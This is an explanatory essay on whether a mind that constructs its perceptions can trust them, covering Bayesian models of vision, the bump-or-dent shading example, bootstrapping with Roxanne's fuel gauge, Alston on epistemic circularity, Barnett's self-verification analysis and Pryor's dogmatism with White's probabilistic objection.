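# Whether a mind that constructs its own reality can trust its perceptions

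## How a mind constructs what it perceives, and what trusting it means

Perception is how a person, an animal or a machine forms a view of its surroundings from signals such as light, sound and pressure. These signals alone do not determine what the surroundings are like. Vision scientists commonly hold that the brain fills in the rest using knowledge of what the world usually contains, so what a person sees is partly constructed. Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether anyone has good reason to believe the senses, and the constructive view makes this question harder to answer because people have to check what they perceive by looking again, touching or remembering, each of which seems to involve construction too.

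### Perception as inference

The eye receives a flat image of a solid world, and many different worlds would produce the same image. In *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004) describe how a sharply curved cylinder seen from high up, a flatter one seen from low down and a hollow one seen from a third position can all project the same outline onto the retina. Materials are also hard to identify from an image, since polished silver looks drastically different from one setting to the next. In *Bayesian Modelling of Visual Perception*, Mamassian, Landy and Maloney give the example of a line drawing of a cube. Infinitely many solid figures would project to those lines, yet people usually report seeing only two, one at a time, so something besides the drawing must rule out the rest.

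Hermann von Helmholtz, a German physicist and physiologist, proposed in 1867 that the visual system automatically supplements the image with knowledge of scenes and of how images form. He called this process unconscious inference. People don't consciously reason their way to seeing a cup, and they may not be aware of the knowledge involved, so experimenters have to discover it from patterns in their answers.

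The modern version of Helmholtz's idea uses Bayes' rule, a theorem about how probabilities should change with evidence. Let S stand for a possible scene and I for the image:

p(S | I) = p(I | S) × p(S) / p(I)

The prior, p(S), is the probability of the scene before the image arrives. The likelihood, p(I | S), is the probability that this scene would produce this image. The term p(I) is the probability of the image over all the scenes that might have caused it. It is the same for every candidate scene and only scales the resulting probabilities so that they add up to one. The posterior, p(S | I), is the probability of the scene given the image. Often several scenes would produce the image equally well. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues point out in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* that the prior can then determine which scene is most probable.

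To use likelihoods, a perceiver needs a generative model, an internal model that can produce the signals to be expected from a given scene. Mamassian, Landy and Maloney illustrate this with a game. A demon draws two lines that meet at an angle on a clear sheet, spins the sheet about a horizontal axis, and asks an observer who now sees an angle of 135 degrees what the true angle is. To find the likelihood of 95 degrees, the observer can draw that angle on another sheet and spin it a thousand times. About five spins come out close to 135 degrees, so the likelihood is roughly 0.005. If the observer repeats this for every other angle, the best guess based on likelihood alone is 135 degrees. But if the observer knows that the demon favours right angles, with a bell curve centred on 90 degrees and a standard deviation of 30, the most probable answer drops to about 125 degrees. A stronger preference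 would lower it further.

### A bump or a dent

A shaded disc is a purer case than the demon's game, where the image carries a good deal of the information. When a grey circle is bright at the top and fades to dark at the bottom, most people see a ball or a bump. If they turn the picture upside down, they see a hollow. *Learning to Use Illumination Gradients as an Unambiguous Cue* calls this effect compelling even when the shading is not physically accurate. But a dent lit from below is also bright at the top, because its upper wall faces the lamp.

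Suppose light comes from above with probability 0.9, bumps and dents are equally common, and shape and lighting are independent. There are four possible scenes.

| Scene | Prior | Likelihood of a bright top | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, light from above | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Dent, light from above | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Bump, light from below | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Dent, light from below | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |

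The products add up to 0.50, which is p(I), and 0.45 divided by 0.50 is 0.9, so there is a 90% probability that the disc is a bump. The image rules out two of the four scenes but fits the other two equally well, so the answer is 0.9 only because the assumption about light was 0.9.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the bump is therefore a fiction. If light really does come from above nine times in ten, an observer who always answers "bump" to such a disc is right nine times in ten. One who refused to assume anything about light would be tossing a coin. Construction from a good prior makes perception more accurate. It cannot make it infallible: Kersten and colleagues note that even an ideal observer, whose guesses are the best possible on average, may "see" illusions. (Real observers may do slightly worse than ideal. Mamassian and colleagues report that people and animals often give each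 answer as often as it is probable, a habit that would here bring the score down to 82%.)

The accuracy depends on how well the prior matches the surroundings. If the observer moves to a mine where the lamps stand on the floor nine times in ten, the same inference, made with the same confidence, is right once in ten. Each disc would look the same as before. Accuracy also requires a list of candidate scenes in the right vocabulary for describing the world, and Prakash and colleagues stress that the standard Bayesian account takes this for granted. If the list left out the true scene, no choice of prior would let the observer find it.

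The 0.9 is a round figure for illustration, but the assumption about light is real. Mamassian and colleagues showed people a shaded surface with raised strips, turned it to various angles, and asked whether the narrow or the wide strips stood out. Their answers changed with the angle in a way that fitted a preference for light from above and slightly to the left. *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* reports that the average peak of this preference is almost directly overhead, with a spread of about 69 degrees at half its height, so the preference is broad, and it varies from person to person.

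The example's other assumption, that bumps and dents are equally common, describes human vision less well. People tend to see shapes as convex, and in one experiment in *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows* this bias completely overrode the preference for overhead light. With the example's numbers, an observer would see a disc that is bright at the bottom as a bump only if their prior for bumps was above 0.9.

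There is also some reason not to take the mathematics too literally. Researchers usually estimate these priors by choosing the values that best fit the same answers the priors are meant to explain. Mamassian and colleagues even had to let the width of a prior change with the contrast of the picture, although a prior is supposed to be fixed before the picture appears. The experiments are strong evidence that assumptions determine how people see ambiguous images, but weaker evidence that brains multiply probabilities.

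Experience can correct the mind's assumptions to some extent. *The perception of shape from shading in a new light* (Proulx, 2014) found that a lamp in the room altered the shape people saw in a shaded picture, even when an obstruction kept its light off the picture. The assumed direction of light therefore seems to depend on the scene rather than being hard-wired. It also differs between kinds of judgment. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (Kobayashi, Zavagno and Morikawa, 2021) found that people judged shape as if the light came from well to the left, and lightness as if it came from almost directly above.

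All this adjustment improves accuracy, but it depends on perception itself, since a viewer learns where the lamp is by seeing it. Kersten and colleagues suggest that people may also learn an object's shape on the rare occasions when they see it clearly, for instance when a camouflaged thing moves, and rely on that knowledge later when the view is poor. Philosophers call it epistemic circularity when someone defends a source of belief with premises that come from that same source.

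Predictive processing is a current theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and revises its model when the signals differ from its predictions. The theory has popularized the slogan that reality is a "controlled hallucination". Thompson, in *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, traces the slogan back to Helmholtz and objects that perception gives people access to how things are around them. The disc example supports him at least in part, because the fact that the viewer inferred a bump does not show that there isn't one.

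### Seeing truly and believing reasonably

Veridical perception, illusion and hallucination are usually defined by how an experience relates to its object, which leaves open how the experience came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Perception* (2005) calls an experience veridical if someone perceives an ordinary object and it appears as it is. In an illusion, the object appears other than it is. In a hallucination, there is no such object, though the experience seems just like a perception of one. Someone who sees a bump where there is a real bump lit from above perceives veridically. If the object is a dent lit from below that looks the same, the experience is an illusion, and if nothing is there, it is a hallucination. For any veridical perception, we can imagine an illusion or a hallucination that introspection could not tell apart from it. These imagined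 cases are thought experiments and differ from the experiences that drugs or illness produce.

Seeing differs from believing, since a viewer who knows about the trick with the lamp may still see a bump without believing it is there. Justification applies to the belief and makes it reasonable to hold, whether or not it is true. A viewer who mistakes the dent for a bump has a false belief that may still be justified. Someone who decides on a whim that it is a dent has a true belief with no justification.

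A belief can also lose some or all of its justification. Information that has this effect is called a defeater. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a worker who believes a widget is blue because it looks blue, then learns that it is under a blue light. The widget may still be blue, but its look no longer supports the belief. Likewise, a viewer of the disc who learns that the lamp is on the floor must rule out the two scenes with light from above, and the probability of a bump falls from 90% to zero.

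Some philosophers count the blue light itself as a defeater, even if nobody knows about it. They hold that it prevents the worker from knowing the colour, though the worker's belief about it may still be justified. Others count only what is in the worker's mind, such as a belief about the light, and hold that this removes the justification itself. The second sense matters more for a mind that wants to judge its own perceptions, because it cannot respond to a fault it doesn't suspect.

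Philosophers disagree about what justifies a perceptual belief. Two viewers might have the same experiences, memories and thoughts, though one lives in a world lit mostly from above and the other in the mine. Both see a bump and believe it is there. Internalists hold that justification depends on the subject's own mental life, or on reasons the subject can find by reflection, so two people who are alike on the inside are justified in the same beliefs. For them, the viewer in the mine is unlucky but no less reasonable. Externalists hold that justification can also depend on something outside the mind. According to reliabilism, the best-known externalist view, a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows this. On that view, only the belief formed in sunlight is justified.

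The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes one case that favours internalism and one that favours externalism. In the first, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant with no evidence that he has this power, who one day finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and comes from a reliable process, yet BonJour took it to be plainly unjustified. Amia Srinivasan answered with Nour, a young woman of Arab descent who comes away from a friendly dinner convinced that her host is racist. She cannot name anything he did to show it, but he is racist, and she has unconsciously registered his cues. Srinivasan thinks that Nour knows this and that her belief is justified. Many externalists would draw on both cases and require reliability together with some condition on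 the believer. Alvin Goldman, who developed reliabilism, adds that the believer must not have reasons to think the process unreliable.

### Three questions about self-trust

Self-trust means relying on one's own faculties, such as sight and memory, without independent proof that they are reliable. Everyone does this. *Epistemological Problems of Perception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, finds an old argument against it in Sextus Empiricus, Augustine and Descartes. According to this argument, nobody is justified in believing appearances without a good reason to think they are accurate, and there is no such reason, because any evidence for their accuracy would rest on further appearances. If so, nobody is justified in any perceptual belief.

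The argument has two main premises, and answering one does not answer the other. Anyone who thinks a mind can prove that its perceptions are reliable denies the second premise. Descartes tried to prove this without using his senses, by arguing from the existence of a perfect God, but few have found his argument convincing. Later philosophers, including Bertrand Russell and Laurence BonJour, argued that an external world is the best explanation of experience. They must explain what makes one explanation better than another, and critics add that the argument can justify an ordinary perceiver's beliefs only if that perceiver in some sense possesses it.

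Philosophers who think a mind may trust its perceptions without proof reject the first premise. Reliabilists reject it because they think reliable perception can justify a belief even if the perceiver is unaware that it is reliable. Some internalists reject it because they think the way things look justifies a belief until there is reason to doubt it. Those who want an argument first object that such principles are merely assumed, which in Russell's phrase has "the advantages of theft over honest toil".

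It takes experiments to find out whether a mind notices when its perceptions are wrong, because neither philosophical answer settles it. The viewer in sunlight has an excellent prior, and both internalists and reliabilists could call the resulting beliefs justified, but the viewer is still wrong about one disc in ten. The viewer could use the figure of 0.9 to work out how often to expect a mistake, but not which disc it will be, since the bumps and the dents look the same. To catch the error, the viewer needs another signal, such as the feel of the surface or a glimpse of the lamp. A mind might pick up nearly all such signals without any proof of its own reliability, and having a sound proof doesn't guarantee that it will notice any of them.

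## Checking a fuel gauge against its own readings

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who never checks her fuel gauge against anything else. The gauge works well, but she has no reason to believe or doubt that it does. In Barnett's version of the story, in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (2013), she cannot see into the tank or remember whether she filled it recently. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She combines this with her belief about what the gauge reads and concludes that the reading was correct. On the second day it reads "¼", so she believes that the tank is a quarter full and counts another correct reading. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings and no mistakes, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

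Hardly anyone thinks Roxanne has learned anything about her gauge. Philosophers call her procedure bootstrapping, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps. Vogel used the case against reliabilism, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* goes through his reasoning. Looking at a dial is a reliable way to learn what it reads. Because the gauge happens to work, Roxanne's way of learning the fuel level is reliable too. So is generalizing from many cases. If reliable processes are enough for knowledge, she ends up knowing that her gauge is reliable without ever testing it. Vogel thought this was absurd and blamed reliabilism for allowing it.

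### The same argument about the senses

Roxanne's reasoning resembles an older argument by Descartes. He argued that whatever he perceived "clearly and distinctly" was true because a perfect God would not deceive him. By this phrase he meant what the intellect grasps plainly, as it grasps that two and three make five. But he accepted the steps of his proof of God because he perceived them clearly and distinctly. His readers soon noticed this problem, now known as the Cartesian circle. In the eighteenth century the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid compared such attempts to settling whether a man is honest by asking him, which fails because a liar would also say yes. Reid thought that anyone who uses reasoning to show that reasoning can be trusted makes the same mistake.

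Reid counted the reliability of our natural faculties among the "first principles", which people believe as soon as they understand them and which need no argument. In *Thomas Reid on Epistemic Principles* (1985), Alston objects that Reid slides from particular beliefs to a general one. When I look at a tree, it may be evident that the tree is there, but one look can hardly make it evident that perception is generally accurate. Even if people couldn't doubt the general principle, a sceptic could still ask whether our natural convictions are true.

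If the reliability of the senses isn't self-evident, the obvious way to support it is to look at how they have done so far. Lynch and Silva, in *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (2016), set out such a track-record argument in five steps:

1. On many past occasions, my perceptual experiences indicated various things about my surroundings.
2. Those things were true.
3. So my experiences indicated those things, and they were true.
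4. So my experiences were accurate on those occasions.
5. So my perceptual experiences are reliable, and the beliefs I base on them are typically true.

Everything after the second step is ordinary logic and induction, but it is hard to see how anyone could know the second step itself. In *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston (1986) imagines that you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. I can check by looking, but then I'm relying on sight. I could set up a camera, but someone has to look at the photographs. A machine could read the photographs, but someone has to read its output. Even if ecology advanced enough to predict the goldfinch, as astronomers predicted Neptune before anyone had seen it, the prediction would rest on observations.

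Less direct arguments run into the same problem. We predict events successfully and control many of them, and observers usually agree about what is in front of them, which would be strange if perception were badly wrong. But we have to look to learn that a prediction came true, and listen to learn that other people agree. Alston doubts that anyone will find the kind of proof Descartes hoped for, which makes no use of the senses, but he doesn't rule it out. He suspects that memory, introspection and reasoning are in the same position. He calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises from that source.

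The track-record argument is epistemically circular, because anyone who uses it already relies on the senses in accepting the second step. They may never have thought about whether the senses are reliable, but if somebody kept asking why the second step is true, they could eventually answer only that the senses can be trusted. The argument avoids the cruder fault that Alston calls logical circularity, since its conclusion isn't among its premises.

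### What Alston accepted, and the price

Alston nevertheless thought that such an argument could justify its conclusion, because he held that a belief based on how things look is justified unless there is some overriding reason against it. On his view, people depend on their senses in practice, but they don't have to be justified in believing their senses reliable before they can be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch at the window. Circularity would ruin the argument only if they did, because the premises would then depend on the conclusion already being justified. So beliefs about the goldfinch, the tree and the rest can serve as premises, and the belief that perception is reliable can get its first justification from them.

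Alston also had an argument against anyone who asks for more. Suppose a treelike appearance can't justify my belief in a tree unless I am also justified in thinking that such appearances are reliable. By the same standard, the appearance and that further belief wouldn't be enough together unless I were also justified in thinking that this combination is reliable, and so on. At some point a condition has to justify a belief without a further justified belief that the condition is reliable, and Alston saw no reason not to allow this for the appearance itself.

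This is a good reply to the demand for prior proof, but it leaves little use for the track-record argument. Alston admits that the argument cannot persuade anyone who really doubts the senses, because that person won't accept the premises. It also cannot give what he calls full reflective justification, which requires showing that every belief used along the way is justified too. Anyone who tries to show this soon has to use the reliability of the senses as a premise, which makes the argument logically circular. Alston compares this to tying things down with ropes. We can tie down any belief we like, but we can't also tie down every rope we use.

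By 1993 he was more critical of the argument. In a passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he points out that crystal-ball gazing, if it is reliable, also has a track record that shows it to be reliable. People ask whether a source is reliable to separate the ones they can trust from the ones they can't, so an argument that works equally well for both is "a stone instead of bread". Roxanne's story counts against the reply that the argument only fails to persuade doubters and can still justify the belief of someone who has no doubts. The encyclopedia notes that nobody in the story doubts the gauge or needs persuading. Roxanne simply doesn't know whether it works, and her ten days still seem to teach her nothing.

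Lynch and Silva think Alston's position has greater drawbacks than he admitted. One is practical: people who have to make decisions together should sometimes be able to give each other reasons for trusting a method, and a circular argument gives no reason to someone who has challenged it. They illustrate the other drawback with a story about two women looking at a lake. Susan believes what she sees. Sally has the same experience but believes that there is no lake and that she is inside a computer simulation, as in *The Matrix*. She gets by because she always acts as if the lake were there. Each woman can compile a flawless track record for her own way of forming beliefs. When Susan realizes this, she stops believing that her perception is reliable and suspends judgment.

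Lynch and Silva feel strongly that nobody could blame Susan for giving up her belief. But she has read Alston, on whose view her track-record argument still justifies that belief, and we may suppose that she justifiably thinks it does. She then thinks she has good grounds for a belief but refuses to hold it, which Lynch and Silva regard as a kind of hypocrisy that always deserves blame. If she can't be both blameless and to blame, at least one of these assumptions must be false. They find no good reason to say that circular arguments can justify beliefs except during disagreements like this one, so they question whether such arguments can justify beliefs at all. Alston's defenders can reply that Susan gives Sally too much weight, since she could have worked out long before they met that someone might form beliefs in Sally's way. The objection is therefore only as strong as the intuition that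 Susan may suspend judgment.

Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, argues more directly that epistemically circular arguments never justify their conclusions. His main premise is that evidence can justify a belief only if it is not unreasonable to think that the belief would be true in most nearby situations where the evidence looked the same. Many unreliable sources, including crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings held against the evidence, can each show a perfect record when checked against their own outputs, so such a record is a poor sign of reliability. Kallestrup, in *Bootstrap and rollback*, also finds recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge inadequate.

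Siding with the critics creates a problem, however. The simplest way to rule out Roxanne's procedure is to say that a source gives knowledge only to someone who already knows that it is reliable. But people usually learn that a source is reliable by learning that some of what it yields is true. If each piece of knowledge requires the other first, nobody can have either. This is the ancient problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a real paradox with no completely satisfactory solution.

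### Where Roxanne goes wrong

To find the exact step at which the reasoning fails, Barnett first separates two procedures. Besides Roxanne, he describes Raymond, who visits an island from the logic puzzles, where knights always answer correctly, knaves always answer incorrectly, and fools answer at random. Raymond asks an islander whether he is a knight, hears "yes", and believes him. Barnett calls this self-verification. Raymond takes the islander's own word that he is reliable, as in Reid's example of the honest man, whereas Roxanne reads her gauge only for the petrol level and works out its reliability afterwards.

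Another difference is that only Raymond's procedure could have given an unfavorable result. His islander might have said "no", as a fool would half the time. Roxanne's comparison can't go against the gauge, because she believes whatever it reads and marks the reading correct. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* and other contributions to the debate over bootstrapping propose a ban on such "no-lose" investigations.

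According to Barnett, though, Roxanne and Raymond make the same basic mistake, and they make it before they use a source to judge itself. They trust a source that they have no reason to think is reliable. Without such a reason, they shouldn't believe it about anything, including its own reliability. Roxanne was already wrong to believe on the first morning that her tank was full.

His reason is that no later step in her reasoning seems open to objection. If she is justified in believing that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she can infer that the reading is correct. She can do the same for the other nine days. A gauge with five possible readings that moved at random would be right ten times in a row only about once in ten million tries, so it would be odd to accept all ten matches and remain unsure whether the gauge works.

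Some philosophers have tried to block one of these steps. One idea is that small risks of error add up, so a reader can be justified in believing each claim in a long book but not that the book contains no mistakes. Barnett answers that ten readings are too few for this, because a gauge that is right 99.9% of the time still has a 99% chance of giving ten correct readings in a row. Someone could also say that Roxanne isn't justified in believing that the reading is correct, even though it follows from two things she is justified in believing. But then either she is justified in keeping an open mind about something that she can see must be true if her other beliefs are, or no attitude towards it is justified.

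So it seems better to deny her the first belief. That doesn't mean she should ignore the gauge. Barnett works out how much confidence a doubtful source deserves. Take a source that answers yes-or-no questions and is either always right or merely guessing, with a probability of one half for each. The probability that its next answer is correct is

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾.

He calls this figure the source's expected reliability, and it is how confident one should be in an answer when there is no other evidence about the question. Having this much confidence in each answer gives no reason to trust the source more. After ten answers, the probability that all ten are correct is ½ × 1 + ½ × (½)¹⁰, or about 0.5005, and the probability that the source is always right is still one half. But a person who is more than three-quarters sure of every answer must think the source is more likely than not to be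 always right, without any new evidence for it.

The rule also applies to people who initially have good reason to trust their source. Barnett adapts a case in which Charles knows that his barometer is equally likely to be reliable or perfect. If "reliable" means right 95% of the time, he should be 97.5% confident of each reading. Instead he becomes certain of each one, counts it as correct, and after a hundred days concludes that the barometer is perfect. People make the same mistake when they go from "my eyes are usually right" to "my eyes have never been wrong" based only on what they saw.

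### What a source's word about itself is worth

Self-verification isn't always worthless. Barnett imagines Carol, who knows that an islander is either a knight or a fool, with a probability of one half for each. She asks whether he is a knight, and he says that he is. A knight would certainly say this, and a fool would say it half the time, so the probability that he is a knight rises to

(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = ⅔.

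Had he told her that another islander was a knight, about whom she was equally unsure, she should have been three-quarters confident of it. The difference may seem strange, since a fool is no worse at answering questions about himself than at answering others. But when a fool is wrong about someone else, he may call a knight a fool or a fool a knight. When he is wrong about himself, he can only be a fool claiming to be a knight, so all the errors of this kind fall among the favourable reports. (A language model's statement of how confident it is in an answer is also a source's word about itself.)

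The gain disappears once knaves are possible. Suppose the three types are equally likely. A knave also says that he is a knight, because the true answer is "no". After hearing "yes", Carol should give a probability of 0.4 to a knight, 0.4 to a knave and 0.2 to a fool. He is probably a knight or a knave, but she can't tell which, and the expected reliability of his next answer is still one half.

This matters for the Cartesian circle. Keith DeRose defended Descartes by pointing out that reason might have turned out to undermine itself, so the fact that it didn't gives us some reason to trust it. Barnett replies that Descartes was worried about a demon who had designed his reason to go wrong. We would expect a faculty designed that way to pass its own checks. The defence may have some force against the possibility that reason is no better than guessing, but it has none against the demon.

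### Ten readings and a dipstick

Bayes' rule gives a way to measure how much a check is worth. For two rival hypotheses it is easiest to use in the form of odds:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the gauge is reliable / probability of the evidence if it is not)

Suppose Roxanne starts with a probability of 0.5 that her fuel gauge is reliable. Each day for ten days, she reads the fuel level from the gauge and finds that it matches the gauge's reading. This match is certain whether the gauge is reliable, stuck, broken or painted on. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the probability stays at 0.5 no matter how many days she checks.

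Now suppose she also checks the tank with a dipstick each morning. Suppose a reliable gauge matches the dipstick with probability 0.95 and an unreliable one with probability 0.25, and that for either kind of gauge, each morning's result is independent of the others. One match multiplies the odds that the gauge is reliable by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8. Ten matches multiply them by 3.8¹⁰, or about 630,000. A mismatch multiplies them by 0.05/0.75, or 1/15.

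| Ten mornings' evidence | Odds that the gauge is reliable | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ten matches with its own readings | 1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| Ten matches with the dipstick | about 630,000 to 1 | 0.999998 |
| Nine matches with the dipstick, one mismatch | about 11,000 to 1 | 0.9999 |
| Three matches with the dipstick, seven mismatches | about 1 to 3 million | 0.0000003 |

The dipstick is so much more informative because its results would almost certainly have contradicted the gauge if the gauge were bad. An unreliable gauge has about a one-in-a-million chance of matching the dipstick ten times in a row. The dipstick doesn't have to be perfect, as long as a good gauge matches it much more often than a bad one does.

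Real drivers get such checks without trying. Bondy notes that the needle sinks towards "empty" as they drive and rises after they refuel. He thinks most track-record arguments outside philosophy are harmless because somebody has checked the record in another way. A source's own statements can sometimes supply part of the check. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* argues that judging a witness by the witness's own testimony need not be vicious, provided that there is plenty of testimony and one assesses it critically. A long story can contradict itself or fit badly with what the listener knows, so a witness can fail this test, as a gauge would if it climbed from "¼" to "full" without a stop for petrol. Roxanne never checks whether her gauge's readings make sense together.

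### What checks the eyes that read the dipstick

The figures of 0.95 and 0.25 assume that Roxanne reads the dipstick properly. Suppose there is a 1% chance that she doesn't, and instead always sees the oily line where the gauge leads her to expect it. If so, she will get ten matches whether or not the gauge is reliable. Allowing for this possibility, the probability of ten matches is about 0.60 with a reliable gauge and 0.01 with an unreliable one, so ten matches raise the odds that the gauge is reliable by a factor of about 60 instead of 630,000.

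More mornings with the dipstick won't fix this. After twenty matches in a row the factor is down to about 36, because even a reliable gauge should have missed about once by then, and a perfect run begins to look like wishful reading. She would do better to change the procedure, for instance by reading the stick before she looks at the gauge, or by asking a passenger who hasn't seen the gauge to read it. The value of the check depends on whether both results could go wrong in the same way at the same time, as they would with two gauges wired to one faulty sensor.

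Touch can check sight in the same way. Roxanne can run a finger along the stick to feel where it is wet, and glare doesn't affect what she feels. If sight and touch were unreliable for different reasons, they would often disagree, so their steady agreement is strong evidence that both are reliable. This partly avoids the circularity, since the argument for sight now has premises from touch. Alston usually treats the senses as a single source, but he says that his points apply equally to narrower sources, and sight alone may not be basic in his sense.

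But someone can then ask what supports touch, and if the answer is sight, the reasoning is still circular. Alston argues that this always happens, because people have a limited number of ways of forming beliefs and soon return to one they have already used. Some faculties are also needed for every check. Roxanne has to remember what the gauge read while she feels the stick, and she has to reason from the match to its explanation. Barnett raises a similar problem for the proposal that reliable senses best explain why experience is coherent. Even if it works for perception, it can't be extended to memory, because people need memory to know that their memories have been coherent so far.

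Some errors can't be revealed by agreement between the senses. In a sufficiently orderly dream, the stick would look wet and feel wet in the same place. The match is then about as probable if all the senses are wrong together as if they are all right, so the fraction in Bayes' rule is close to 1, as it was when Roxanne compared the gauge with itself. Agreement is strong evidence that the senses aren't failing separately, but almost no evidence against a consistent deception. How seriously to take that deception depends on the prior probability one gives it, which the senses can't supply. A mind that constructs what it perceives also has a less fanciful reason to worry. If a single expectation shapes both what Roxanne sees on the stick and what she feels, her two senses are partly dependent, like two gauges that share a sensor, and their agreement is weaker evidence that both are right.

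Each of these calculations starts from something Roxanne has seen, felt or remembered. If the rule against believing an untested gauge also applied to her eyes and memory, she could never begin. Barnett suggests that it doesn't. He proposes that outside sources, such as gauges and other people, need prior support but one's own faculties don't, so a person may also use those faculties to investigate their reliability. Reid saw no such difference between consulting a faculty and taking someone's word. Barnett only sketches the proposal here, and it needs an account of why Roxanne may rely on her eyes, but not her gauge, before testing them.

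## Believing that a table is red because it looks red

The philosopher Stewart Cohen described a case in 2002 that tests whether people may rely on their eyes before checking them. His son wants a red table for his room, and they find one in a shop that looks red. The boy worries that it might be a white table with red lights shining on it. McBride (2017), in *A Puzzle for Dogmatism*, lays out Cohen's answer as a short argument that starts from the fact that the table looks red:

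1. The table is red.
2. A red table can't also be a white one that only looks red because of the lamps.
3. So this isn't a white table under red lamps.

The boy is right to be dissatisfied. A white table under a red lamp would look just like this one, so his father has used the table's look to rule out something that would have produced the same look, and he hasn't checked the lighting. But the faulty step is hard to find. People normally believe that things are red because they look red, the second line is true by definition, and the third follows from the first two. Philosophers call this the problem of easy knowledge. Cohen reaches his conclusion after one look at the table, while Roxanne needed ten days of bootstrapping to reach hers about the fuel gauge.

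The argument sounds no better when it addresses someone who doesn't doubt that the table is red. In 2005 Cohen changed the story to remove the doubt. In this version, which *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes, the son accepts that his father knows the table is red and not a trick, and is just curious how his father knows. The father gives the same answer as before.

One response is to accept the first line but deny that its justification carries over to the third. Fred Dretske argued this way about a visitor to a zoo, who on his view can know that the animals in a pen are zebras without knowing that they aren't cleverly disguised mules. This means giving up a principle called closure, which holds that someone with justification for a claim also has justification for whatever they can see follows from it. Without closure, the father could reasonably say, "It's red, but I have no reason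 to think it isn't white under a red lamp." Few philosophers want to allow that, so most of the debate is about what justifies the first line.

### Taking the look at face value

Pryor (2000), in *The Skeptic and the Dogmatist*, argues that when a person has an experience that represents something as being so, the experience gives them immediate, prima facie justification for believing it. "Immediate" means that the justification doesn't rest on justification for believing anything else, and "prima facie" means that further evidence can defeat it. The father therefore needs no opinion about the lamps or his eyesight to be justified in believing that the table is red, though he loses that justification if an assistant tells him about the coloured spotlights. Pryor calls this view dogmatism. Michael Huemer defends a similar view, phenomenal conservatism, which extends the principle from perception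 to whatever seems true to a person, including what they seem to remember.

Pryor mainly argues that this is the natural thing to say about perception, and that the usual objections to it fail. Under his definition, an immediately justified belief need not be certain or self-evident, though many philosophers assumed it must be. He also distinguishes being justified in a belief from being able to defend it. He quotes Robert Audi's comparison with a little child, who can have a good character without being able to defend it against attack.

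This explains why Roxanne may trust her eyes before she can trust her gauge. In one of Pryor's examples, a driver sees a fuel gauge read "E" and believes that the tank is empty. The driver's experience represents the needle and the letter but not the tank, so the belief about the tank also rests on background knowledge about cars and gauges. Roxanne has no such knowledge about her gauge, but she doesn't need any to believe what she sees on the dial.

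Pryor limits immediate justification to "perceptually basic" propositions, which a person seems to see directly and not by seeing something else. That there is a light ahead is one. That there is a policeman ahead is not, because it depends on seeing a blue coat and knowing what policemen wear. He leaves it to psychologists to find the exact boundary. (He accepts that beliefs can affect how things look, but denies that the justification then comes from those beliefs.)

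Wright (2007), in *The Perils of Dogmatism*, doubts that "that wall is red" is basic in Pryor's sense. Pryor holds that when a basic proposition is false, the perceiver must have misperceived something. Wright argues that someone who looks at a white wall under red light may be seeing perfectly well, because the wall does look red in that light. If so, the look immediately justifies only the belief that something there looks red. Dogmatists can reasonably resist this objection, because seeing a white wall as red is an illusion by the usual definition, so the viewer has misperceived the wall's colour.

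Another of Wright's cases is harder for them. Suppose the father is in a double-blind trial of a drug that temporarily inverts people's colour experience. Half the participants have taken the drug and half a placebo, and he has no idea which he took. The table looks red to him. Clearly he shouldn't believe it is red on that basis. But on Pryor's view, his justification stands unless he has reason to doubt his colour vision, and his evidence is balanced. If having reason to doubt means having reason to believe that his vision is faulty, he has none, so he keeps his justification. If it means having reason to be undecided, he loses it, but Wright thinks anybody with no evidence either way also has such a reason, so ordinary perceivers lose their justification too.

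A dogmatist can answer that a 50% chance of a fault is alarming news to someone who had no reason to expect one. I think that describes the case correctly, but it assumes that the chance of a fault was much lower before he heard about the drug. Wright's opponents have to explain why that low starting figure is reasonable.

Wright also imagines asking a dogmatist why he believes what he sees. The dogmatist answers that it looks that way and that he has no reason to think his eyes are defective. When asked whether it is reasonable to trust one's eyes in the absence of such a reason, he says he needn't have a view. Wright finds this irresponsible. He grants that six-year-old Sophie, who can't yet think about whether her eyes are reliable, seems justified in believing that her bedroom is untidy. But an adult who has understood the question may have to meet a higher standard. Pryor would say that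 Wright has confused having justification with claiming it. Wright replies that, if so, dogmatism has little to offer anyone who wants to know what they are in a position to claim, as Cohen's son did.

### How seeing red makes the trick more likely

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that Pryor's view conflicts with the laws of probability. Suppose the prior for a red table is 0.2 and the prior for a white table under red light is 0.01. Suppose too that either is certain to look red and that nothing else would. Then

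p(looks red) = 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.21

p(red table | looks red) = 0.2 / 0.21 ≈ 0.952

p(trick | looks red) = 0.01 / 0.21 ≈ 0.048

The father can now be about 95% confident that the table is red. But a trick is also nearly five times as probable as before, because he has ruled out every case in which the table wouldn't look red. His confidence that there is no trick should therefore fall from 0.99 to 0.952.

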